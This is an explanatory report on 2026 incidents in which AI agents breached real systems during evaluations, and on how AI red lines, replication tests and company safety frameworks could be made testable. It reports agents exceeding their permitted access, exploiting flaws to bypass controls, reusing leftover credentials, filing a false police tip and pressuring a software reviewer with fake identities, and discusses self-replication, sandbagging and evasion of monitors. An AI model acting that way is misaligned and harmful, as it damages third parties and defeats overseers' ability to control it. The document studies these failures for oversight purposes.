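OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents' message board in the shared software repository dated back to May. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet through the repository without permission, and an internal team noticed around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity evaluation, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the repository crashed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline and closed some of the gaps. It resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

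Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. Independent evidence about them is limited. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, which excludes the decision of 27 June.

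Even the alert of 19 July concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days before the alert, but OpenAI did not connect the two until 20 July. Shutting down the models took longer than stopping the test. OpenAI ended all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had overlooked.

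Anthropic found its cases by searching for them. It began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by the next. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case in September. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says one of the cases happened in January and was discovered in August, about seven months later.

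For the wider search, Anthropic filtered the transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the filter flagged. It found no other cases as severe as the four, but in late September it discovered a group of less severe ones, including some on US government agency websites. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that they included exploiting basic software flaws, submitting forms and bypassing restrictions on public data. Anthropic disclosed them on 9 October and described their real-world impact as minimal.

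In one of these, the false police tip, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and claimed to recall seeing someone who matched a description. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, its instructions told it not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but did not explicitly rule out forms. Most people would have taken the instructions to cover a false statement to the police, so the case illustrates the difference between a limit that a person would infer and a written one.

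The UK's AI Security Institute, or AISI, was the quickest to respond. It had given agents a hard cybersecurity exercise with internet access and without the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who rejected the code. A general security alert drew attention to the activity on 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour. Live monitoring designed for the exercise would have raised the alarm sooner, but AISI had none.

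Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. The real uncertainty is larger, because some agents reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left for them, so the runs were not independent. The rate also differed between models. Nine of the ten runs came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 runs in total, and one came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which made 35. The other five models made 44 runs without any such action.

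These percentages don't apply to ordinary use, where the filters are on and few people give agents hacking exercises. They also don't measure how often agents fail to yield, because AISI had not told the agents to avoid such actions and nobody ordered them to stop until the end.

### Breaking a limit and refusing to stop

The incidents are boundary violations, in which agents went where they should not have gone or did things outside their task. They provide little evidence about whether an agent would obey an order to stop, because people shut the agents down directly instead of telling them to stop. AISI terminated the runs and isolated the machines, and OpenAI stopped the evaluations and blocked them from starting again. These interventions worked once they were made, but they tested only the infrastructure.

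The agent in AISI's worst case comes closest to a refusal. When someone publicly challenged its code, it tried to make its earlier activity look harmless and considered coming back under a new identity. But the people who ran the software project had no authority over the agent. An agent that ignores an outsider's objection might still obey its principal, although it would be unwise to count on that.

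An agent's actions can also have consequences after it has been stopped. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found keys and code that agents from the earlier incident had left in a shared system, and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping every agent involved in the original break-in would not have prevented this. Testers should therefore check both that a run has ended and whether it left accounts, credentials or files that a later agent could use.

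The distinction affects how a company should spend its effort. Tests of obedience are the right response to agents that might ignore an order to stop. But in these incidents, the agents kept going because nobody had noticed them or because the people who had noticed didn't give the order, so training the agents to obey perfectly would have made no difference until someone gave it.

### How much misconfiguration explains

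In July, Anthropic argued that its incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and nobody had told them where they were allowed to look. Because of a misunderstanding with the partner that had built the exercises, the models did have internet access, and they treated the real systems they found as part of the simulation.

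Other evidence supports this view. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable within the intended scope. One of OpenAI's training tasks in May required files that the agent had no permitted way to reach. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a search of the company's recent internal evaluations found models using various misconfigurations, but none breaking out of a properly working test environment to reach outside resources that were off limits.

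Misconfiguration let many of the agents reach real systems, but it doesn't explain as well what they did there. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company it was attacking was real, and continued each time. Claude Mythos 5 correctly noted that publishing a malicious package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then reasoned its way to the conclusion that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped on its own when it worked out that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. All three had received the same false information about internet access, so that can't account for their different behaviour. But their scenarios also differed, and Anthropic warns against reading much into three cases.

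At AISI, some agents took unsanctioned actions even though they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended. OpenAI's agents exploited unknown flaws to get past controls that were in place. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. According to CyberScoop's news report *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

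Anthropic has since revised its explanation. Its July account relied on what Claude had written in its reasoning. In September, the company said it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" on that basis, as quoted in noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. For the new assessment, it reran parts of the transcripts and examined the models' internal activity. It now names recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm, as one of the causes.

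The two explanations are compatible. Either a well-built test environment or a careful agent may be enough to prevent damage, but here the environments had openings and the agents tended to use them. Fixing the configuration is the quicker remedy, and it would probably have prevented Anthropic's four cases. Relying on it alone would be a mistake, because nobody can be sure of finding every opening before an agent does. AISI also concludes that containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries.

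### Testing the people and the alarms

In the earlier timing example, the manager needed 30 seconds to notice a problem and four minutes to decide what to do. In the 2026 incidents, people took between three days and seven months to notice. At OpenAI in June, people noticed about a day after the agents took over the repository, then decided to let the run continue. Neither ControlBench nor the shutdown experiments measure how long people take to notice a problem and decide what to do, or whether they choose to stop the agent, because the testers supply the order or the limit themselves.

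A company can measure it with a drill. Without telling the staff on duty, the company could have an agent attempt something forbidden but harmless, such as contacting a dummy address outside its test environment. It would record how long the staff took to notice, who decided what to do, and how long it took to stop every copy of the agent. Some drills should fall at night or on a weekend, and some should produce an ambiguous alert like the one on 27 June, since an obvious emergency would not test anyone's judgement.

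Automatic blocking can remove most of the delay. Besides pausing some of its work, Anthropic announced measures in August that include a classifier to detect unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Such a classifier should be tested as carefully as the agent. Even if it catches all of 300 planted attempts, its true miss rate could still be one in a hundred. If all 300 are variations on attempts its designers already know about, the result gives little assurance that it would catch a new kind. Testers also have to count its false alarms, because staff who see too many may start to dismiss real alarms and let the run continue.

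## Drawing a red line that can be tested

Staff can practise responding to a breach only if somebody has written down what counts as one. A red line is a behaviour, use or capability that people declare unacceptable in advance, with a stated consequence if a system reaches it. Scientists, campaigners and companies have proposed many red lines since 2024. Most are hard to apply as written because they don't specify some detail needed to decide whether a system has crossed them.

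### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

The company with the invoice agent might adopt three rules:

- Nobody may use the agent to pay anyone on a sanctions list.
- The agent must not add a new payee unless a person has approved it.
- No model that can open a bank account by itself in more than 5% of test runs gets access to the company's money.

The sanctions rule limits what people do with the agent, so an investigator would ask who gave the instruction. The payee rule limits what the agent itself does, whatever anyone asked it to do, so an investigator would check the payment log. The bank account rule limits what the agent is capable of doing, so it has to be checked with a test, and it applies even to a model that has never opened an account and never would.

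The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, a March 2025 article by members of its council on the future of AI, separates limits on how people use AI from limits on how AI systems behave. Its contributors expect governments to enforce limits on use mainly by penalising violations afterwards, as they do with other limits on people. For limits on behaviour, governments could also impose design requirements before a system's release. Red lines on capabilities come mostly from companies' safety frameworks, published policies that list the capabilities a company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold.

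Small differences in wording can turn a limit on behaviour into a limit on capability. The Forum's contributors give the example of a rule that AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves, which limits behaviour. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, limits capability instead, saying that no system "should be able to copy or improve itself" without human approval and assistance. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched a campaign in September 2025, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which gives the example of a ban on systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without human authorisation. This is also a limit on capability, although the campaign lists it under behaviours.

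An agent that can copy itself but never does would cross the scientists' line and the campaign's, but not the Forum's. An agent that is bad at copying itself but succeeds once by luck would cross the Forum's line, and a capability test might have missed the danger.

### What a good line needs

The World Economic Forum's contributors want a red line to have three properties. Clarity means the forbidden behaviour is well defined and measurable. Obvious unacceptability means a violation does severe harm and society plainly regards it as wrong. Universality means the line applies consistently across contexts, places and times. They add that complying should take substantial safety engineering, well beyond a simple output filter.

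They then list nine possible lines and concede that some fall short. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intentions and existing knowledge. Defamation has grey areas, and its definition varies between legal systems. Countries also disagree about which groups a ban on discrimination should protect. The other six lines cover self-replication, breaking into computer systems, physical attacks, impersonating a human, unauthorised surveillance and disclosing private information.

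A ban on breaking into computer systems is clearer than most of these. The Forum's version covers any unauthorised access, so OpenAI's agents crossed it as soon as they entered Hugging Face's systems. The scientists' version covers only the ability to carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. To apply it to Hugging Face, somebody would have to estimate the losses and decide whether they were serious, probably weeks later. The Forum's version is easier to apply, but it also covers an agent that opens a colleague's calendar with a password it found in a shared file, which few people would call a severe harm.

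A red line should also depend on what a system did, not what it believed. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that it was in a simulation before it published a malicious package. If the line covered only attacks that a system knew were real, the verdict would depend on how people interpreted the model's beliefs, and Anthropic has already had to withdraw strong claims about such beliefs.

The three properties don't cover what happens after a breach. For that, the Forum's contributors separately suggest fines, liability and automatic shutdown. They also suggest licences and certification before a system's release, which might require a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a stated use. Unless people settle the consequences of a breach in advance, they will have to argue about them during an emergency, with the developer's commercial plans at stake.

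### Proposals from scientists and campaigners

The IDAIS scientists met in Beijing in March 2024 and proposed five red lines. Besides self-replication and serious cyberattacks, the lines cover systems that substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, systems that act to "unduly increase" their own power, and systems that deceive. The line on power would be hard to test, since people disagree about how much influence is undue.

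The line on deception applies only when a system consistently causes its designers or regulators to misjudge how likely or able it is to cross one of the other four lines. It is meant to protect the tests for those four. It is also the hardest to check, because if a system crossed it successfully, the test results would show no violation.

In a non-binding statement, the scientists called on governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and to make access to global markets depend on whether a country's rules meet an international standard. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads the next day, and the officials were enthusiastic.

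The *Global Call*, which has more than 300 prominent signatories and over 90 supporting organisations, doesn't endorse any particular red line. Its organisers offer examples, such as a ban on delegating nuclear launch decisions to AI, but leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Another of their examples, the termination principle, would forbid anyone to develop a system that people cannot immediately terminate if they lose meaningful control over it. To test this, somebody would have to specify how long "immediately" is and whether the order to terminate must reach every copy of the system.

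The organisers want a treaty, national regulators that can license systems and punish violations, and an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that checks compliance. They asked governments to agree on operational, robustly enforced red lines by the end of 2026.

An agreement between governments by the deadline looks very unlikely. By mid-2026 the organisers reported contact with diplomats from over twenty countries and six workshops in five countries, but no such agreement. They had hoped that states would endorse a first set of lines at the AI summit in India in February, but their list of achievements mentions only a meeting held alongside it. Even their own plan for the end of the year would not meet the deadline, since it aims only for a UN resolution that invites negotiations or a statement by ministers that opens them. Encouragingly, the same six areas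 of concern came up at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety.

### Thresholds that companies set themselves

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The *Global Call* quotes their pledge to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also pledged not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

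The consequence is about as strong as a voluntary promise can be, but each company sets its own thresholds and decides what counts as adequate mitigation. Two companies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either breaking its promise.

The companies' safety frameworks contain the actual thresholds. The companies revise these documents often, sometimes weakening them, so each example here has a date.

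- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its version of April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical level. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help.
- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its version of October 2024, had thresholds for weapons and for AI research. One of them was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic.
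- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its first version of May 2024, defined critical capability levels. A model would reach one of them if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run and sustain copies of itself on rented hardware.

In all three frameworks, reaching a threshold triggers a duty to add safeguards, and a company commits a breach only if it continues without them. The wording of the duty therefore matters as much as the wording of the threshold. For a model above OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity, the *Global Call* quotes an instruction to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Taken literally, this instruction could allow development to resume once the company had specified the safeguards, even if it hadn't built them. A testable version would require somebody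 to check that the safeguards work.

### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published in draft on 14 September 2026, consists mainly of limits on behaviour. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) describes two groups of rules that neither users nor the organisations that deploy the models can override. The Absolute Constraints forbid help with weapons capable of mass harm, offensive cyberattacks and manipulation at scale, among other things. Under the Human Control Requirements, a model must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut it down. It must also stay within its authorised scope, and must not set its own goals, escalate its access, bypass restrictions, hide its actions from auditors or continue working after its authorisation expires.

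Some of these requirements are easier to test than others. Anyone with an accurately timed log can check whether an agent carried on after its authorisation expired. Escalated access is nearly as easy to detect if somebody listed the agent's permissions at the start. The ban on an agent setting its own goals is much harder to apply. If the invoice agent phones a supplier to check changed bank details, it has arguably set itself a goal, but most finance managers would welcome the call.

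Microsoft has begun to turn the code into tests. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), a Greek news report, describes an initial set covering 15 behaviours, each split into attributes a grader can score. In one scenario, the system has to stop a file transfer without deciding on its own to reverse the parts already completed. This is sensible to test because an agent that undoes work after a stop order is still acting. But the published examples are synthetic conversations, which show only what a model writes in response to an order. Agents have acknowledged orders and then carried on, so Microsoft would also need to run a real transfer and check the files.

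The Indian Express, reporting on a Reuters interview with Microsoft AI head Mustafa Suleyman, describes any violation of the code as a failure. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, a model should fail its task rather than break a rule. These standards make clear how to score a test, but not whether Microsoft would withdraw a model that failed it.

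Microsoft had not trained any current model on the draft. It opened a six-week consultation and planned to release a revised version later in 2026 to guide development from 2027. Among other things, it asked the public whether ideas such as "human flourishing" are concrete enough to evaluate, so some of the wording may well change.

Behaviour codes and capability thresholds can exist side by side. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) tracks capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. Anthropic has a scaling policy and also a list of hard constraints on Claude's behaviour, for example that it should never give significant help to a bioweapons attack.

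| Proposal | Where it draws the line | Whom it binds | What follows when a system reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, 2024 | Replication, power seeking, weapons, cyberattacks, deception | Nobody yet, since governments would have to adopt it | Regulators prevent development or release |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Wherever each company sets its thresholds | Companies that signed, voluntarily | No development or release if safeguards can't reduce the risk enough |
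| *Global Call*, 2025 | Wherever states agree | States, and developers through national law | Penalties, with checks by an international body |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 version | High and Critical capabilities in three fields | OpenAI | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical |
| Anthropic's policy, 2024 version | Capabilities in weapons and AI research | Anthropic | Stronger security and limits on use |
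| Google DeepMind's framework, 2024 version | Critical capability levels | Google DeepMind | A response plan with security and deployment measures |
| Microsoft's draft code, 2026 | Harmful assistance, and behaviour that escapes human control | Microsoft's own models | The behaviour counts as a failure |

### Turning "no autonomous replication" into a test

Replication appears in more of these proposals than almost any other danger. The phrase "no autonomous replication" leaves open at least five questions that a regulator would have to settle before testing for it.

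The regulator first has to define a copy. A full copy needs the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the software that runs the agent's loop. But most agents use a model that a company hosts on its own computers. Such an agent could start a second agent by opening another account, without access to the weights. IDAIS also counts creating new systems with similar or greater abilities. The rule needs an exception too, because the invoice agent starts sub-agents as a normal part of its work.

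A human can help an agent copy itself by telling it to, or by providing passwords, money, detailed instructions or purpose-built software. If a tester tells an agent to copy itself, a human has arguably authorised the copy, so the test can show only that the agent is capable of it. To find out whether an agent would copy itself unprompted, testers have to give it some other task, leave it an opportunity to copy itself, and watch what it does.

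The environment also matters a lot. Copying a file to another folder is easy, but taking weights out of a company's data centre requires getting past its security, and renting a server may require passing an identity check.

The required success rate depends on how often an agent can try. An agent that succeeds in one attempt in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. If one success is enough to cause the harm, even a low success rate per attempt may be too high.

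Finally, the regulator has to decide how long a copy must keep running to cross the red line. A copy that an administrator deletes after five minutes is an incident, but one that stays running and makes more copies could become a loss of control.

| Question | Easiest version to pass | Hardest version |
|---|---|---|
| What is a copy? | A second running agent on the same hosted model | Weights and software on a separate machine |
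| Who helps? | Testers give instructions, tools and passwords | The agent has only a general goal |
| Where? | One machine with the weights in an open folder | Guarded data centre and commercial cloud provider |
| How often must it succeed? | Once in many attempts | In most attempts |
| How long must the copy last? | Until it answers a message | Weeks, against people trying to remove it |

Once these are settled, the regulator could write a rule like the following, with numbers that are only examples. A model starts each of 100 runs with a general goal and no working passwords. It reaches the line if, in at least 5 of those runs, it obtains a server from a realistic imitation of a cloud provider, moves its weights there past ordinary security, and keeps a working copy running for a week. People could still argue that the rule is too strict or too lax, but they would no longer argue about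 whether a given model had reached the line.

### Whether AI systems have crossed it

In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They built agents on two models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. The agents created a live, separate copy of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials respectively. With ten trials each, the 95% confidence intervals are about 24% to 76% and about 60% to 98%. Both are well above zero, so the experiment leaves little doubt that these agents could copy themselves when asked.

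The test may have demanded too little of the agents, since it is close to the easiest version on the table's scale. The researchers instructed the agents to replicate and gave them software for operating the computer. The weights were within the agents' reach, and they didn't have to steal anything, pay for a server or hide from anyone.

Pan and colleagues could reasonably reply that the red line sets no minimum difficulty. The scientists in Beijing wrote only that no system should be "able to copy" itself without human approval and assistance, and these agents probably did cross the line as written. But computer worms have copied themselves between machines without help since the 1980s, so a line that forbids any self-copying doesn't pick out the danger the scientists had in mind. The result is better evidence that the line was badly specified than that the agents could escape human control.

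RepliBench, which Black and colleagues published with AISI in April 2025, tests the harder parts separately. Its 86 tasks, in 20 families, cover obtaining resources, getting weights out, installing a copy on new computers and keeping it running. Black and colleagues concluded that the five models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, though they succeeded at many components and were improving quickly. The models could rent cloud servers and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

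Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families. On the hardest versions, it did so in 9. This score counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts were independent, an agent would need a success rate of only 6.7% per attempt to score 50% on a single task. The score is a fair way to measure a danger that has to happen only once, but it doesn't measure how reliably an agent succeeds.

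AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models' success rate on its replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%. These tests, too, cover only parts of the process. If replication took four stages and an agent had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four in about 13% of attempts. The stages are unlikely to be independent, and an agent that could retry a failed stage would do better. Even so, the rise matters more than the exact figure, because a model that fails at only one stage may need just a little human help to complete the process.

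These results are consistent with one another. They differ because they test different versions of the red line. The *Global Call* cites forecasts from a 2024 Google DeepMind evaluation for another version, in which AI systems replicate and spread across the internet. Experts thought this possible as early as late 2025, with a median forecast of 2027. AI systems had already crossed the Fudan group's version of the line before 2025.

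### Where to put a line when progress is gradual

Capabilities usually improve by degrees, so any particular threshold can look arbitrary. With a 5% limit, for example, a model that replicates in 4.9% of runs would pass and one that replicates in 5.1% would fail, even though they pose nearly the same risk.

Laws contain many such numbers. A speed limit of 50 is useful even though 51 is barely more dangerous, because drivers and police can agree on whether somebody exceeded it. A fixed number also lets an AI company build its safeguards before it needs them. It is somewhat less fair close to the line, but that seems acceptable if the alternative is a new argument about every model.

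Replication also has a more natural place to draw a line than most capabilities. Suppose each copy makes an average of R further copies before people find it and shut it down. The natural line is R = 1, because an outbreak below it dies out and one above it may not. If R is 0.8, one escaped agent leads to an average of five agents in total, counting itself. If R is 1.2, each generation is on average a fifth larger than the last, and the tenth generation of copies has about six agents.

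R would be difficult to measure because it depends on how fast people respond as well as on the model. If cloud providers relaxed their identity checks, a model could cross the boundary without improving. But R still defines what a test should estimate, and it shows why the rule should include survival time.

### When companies can move the line

A company that sets its own thresholds can also change them, and it will feel the most pressure to do so when a valuable model is close to reaching one. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked model autonomy, including replication, as a risk category. The April 2025 version moved autonomous replication to a list of research areas that have no High or Critical thresholds.

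Changes like this can have good reasons. RepliBench showed researchers a lot about which stages of replication are hard, and a company that could never revise its thresholds couldn't apply what researchers learned after it wrote them. But outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company is correcting a threshold or weakening its commitment.

A simple safeguard would be to apply a revised threshold only to models whose testing has not begun, and to publish the result under the old threshold as well. An outside body could also maintain the definitions. The *Global Call*'s organisers think companies' definitions of critical capabilities need to be harmonised and strengthened, which would make it harder for any one company to loosen its definitions unnoticed. But an international standard would be slower to correct if it proved wrong.

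### Lines that people see only after a breach

Behaviour lines have the opposite weakness. Their wording can stay the same for years, but the clearest evidence about whether a system will obey them is a violation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI needs a ten commandments* describes how companies could write absolute rules into a model's training, and mostly already do. But agents have not always stayed within the limits their developers imposed, and in the incidents of 2026, people sometimes noticed the violations only months later.

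Discovering harm late may be tolerable if people can repair it. The invoice company can find an unapproved payee in Monday's log and recall the money, as long as the bank's hold hasn't expired. Relying on late discovery would be reckless for an agent that can copy its weights to a stranger's server, because nobody can be sure of deleting every copy.

Testers can check for violations before release by giving an agent a chance to break the rule in a closed environment. Software can also block some forbidden actions during real use, so the log records an attempt rather than a breach. Both methods depend on someone having anticipated the way the agent tries to break the rule. A red line based on capability partly addresses this problem, because it can restrict an agent that is able to do serious damage before anyone knows whether it would.

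### Early-warning thresholds

An early-warning threshold is a lower level, or an easier test, that triggers action before a model reaches the red line. Scientists discussed the idea at an IDAIS meeting in Venice, according to Tsinghua University. Google DeepMind included it in its May 2024 framework. The company aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computation, a measure that includes better algorithms as well as more computing. Because a model can improve between tests, the company said it would set its thresholds low enough to leave a safety margin.

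The margin between the alarm and the red line depends on how fast models improve and how long safeguards take to build. AISI's figures give a rough illustration. If success on replication tests rose from 5% to 60% in two years, the odds of success multiplied by about five each year. At that pace, a model line would go from 20% to 50% in about ten months. An alarm at 20% would therefore come too late for a company with a red line at 50% and safeguards that take a year to build. The company would need the alarm at about 16%, or lower if progress sped up.

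Another reason for a margin is that a model can pass by chance. Under the example rule above, which sets the line at 5 successes in 100 runs, a model whose true success rate is exactly 5% would have fewer than five successes, and so pass, 44% of the time.

| True success rate | Chance of an alarm set at 5 successes | Chance of an alarm set at 2 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5% | 56% | 96% |
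| 10% | 98% | More than 99.9% |

Lowering the alarm threshold to two successes catches nearly every model at the line, but it also stops about a quarter of the models well below it. A false alarm means some weeks of extra testing for a company, so the lower threshold seems right for a danger like replication. More runs would reduce both missed models and false alarms.

Testers can also underestimate a model and so learn late that it has reached or is nearing the red line. The model may do much better with tools they didn't give it, or it may deliberately perform badly because it suspects a test. An easier test helps with missing tools, since a model that can complete most of the stages with some assistance is close to the line, but it does little about deliberate underperformance.

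Scientists at a later meeting in the series cautioned that developments in cybersecurity should serve as a warning about biological risks and possible loss of control, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

An early warning, like a red line, needs a consequence. OpenAI's alert of 27 June had none, because on-call staff let the run continue. To avoid leaving that judgement to whoever is on duty, a company could decide beforehand that the alarm automatically pauses the work and that only a named person who does not run the project can restart it.

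## Judging whether companies keep their red lines

A company can get around a rule like that without openly defying it, either by deciding that the rule doesn't cover the case at hand or by rewriting the rule before it applies. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, gives examples of both from 2025 and 2026. She writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them.

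It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has broken a promise, read it narrowly or withdrawn it, because in each case the company continues its work. To find out which happened, they have to compare dated documents with dated events.

### Six things to find out

1. What exactly did the company promise, and in which version? Under version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind "will" update its safety case for a model. Under version 3.0, it "may".
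2. Which test result triggers the promise, and for which models?
3. Who runs the test?
4. Who decides what to do about the result, and who can overrule them?
5. What did the company do when a model came near the threshold?
6. Did the company change the wording first?

xAI had an unusually clear rule. Its framework of August 2025 barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI's explanation was that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. That is a weak excuse, since coding models often run as agents, and an agent that lies about its work is especially hard to control. The later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit. On a test of 1,000 questions, the margin of error would be about three points either way.

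xAI's record looks worse when the final version of its safety framework is compared with the draft. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) found that the February 2025 draft included capability thresholds that the August version left out. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cybersecurity.

People can also disagree about whether a model is new enough to need testing. Google has committed to fresh evaluations whenever an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google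 had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on it. Even if it hadn't, the higher score looks like a material increase in performance.

### Two attempts to grade the companies

Two groups have graded companies more systematically. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit, scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after the Seoul summit, using 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs the whole process. Scores range from 0% for a criterion the framework doesn't mention to 100% for exemplary treatment. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

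Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Low scores are unsurprising because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

Some of the lowest scores are for the checks that would reveal a broken promise. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored 0% on internal audit. All twelve scored 0% on committing to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. None scored above 50% on having a clear policy of halting development when safeguards fall short.

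These scores measure what companies have written down, and a company can score well without doing any of it. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. A company could also get full marks for defining a threshold that is too high to catch anything dangerous. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and they disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

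The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Five of the nine also appear in the SaferAI study.

| Company | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Score for a policy of halting development (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework grade (Future of Life Institute) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) |
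|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 50% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | 50% | C− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 25% or less | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | 50% | D | F |

The other four companies have published no framework. DeepSeek and Mistral failed overall, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−.

The Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

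The Institute campaigns on AI risk as well as grading companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that it has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. Companies get credit on one of the 37 indicators for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence, and on another for answering the Institute's own survey, which four companies didn't do. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights. Each reviewer also decided how much each indicator counted, and reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't reconstruct how a company got its grade.

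SaferAI supplied both the framework indicators and evidence, so the two assessments are not independent. The finding about pause pledges is more reliable than the grades because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a policy. But neither assessment can establish whether a company has broken its promise, which requires examining particular cases more closely.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

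Gallagher calls Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy the strongest safety commitment any leading AI company had made. In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause if Anthropic could not meet the policy's safety requirements. One of the Institute's reviewers said the policy now calls for "consideration" of a pause, depending on competitors.

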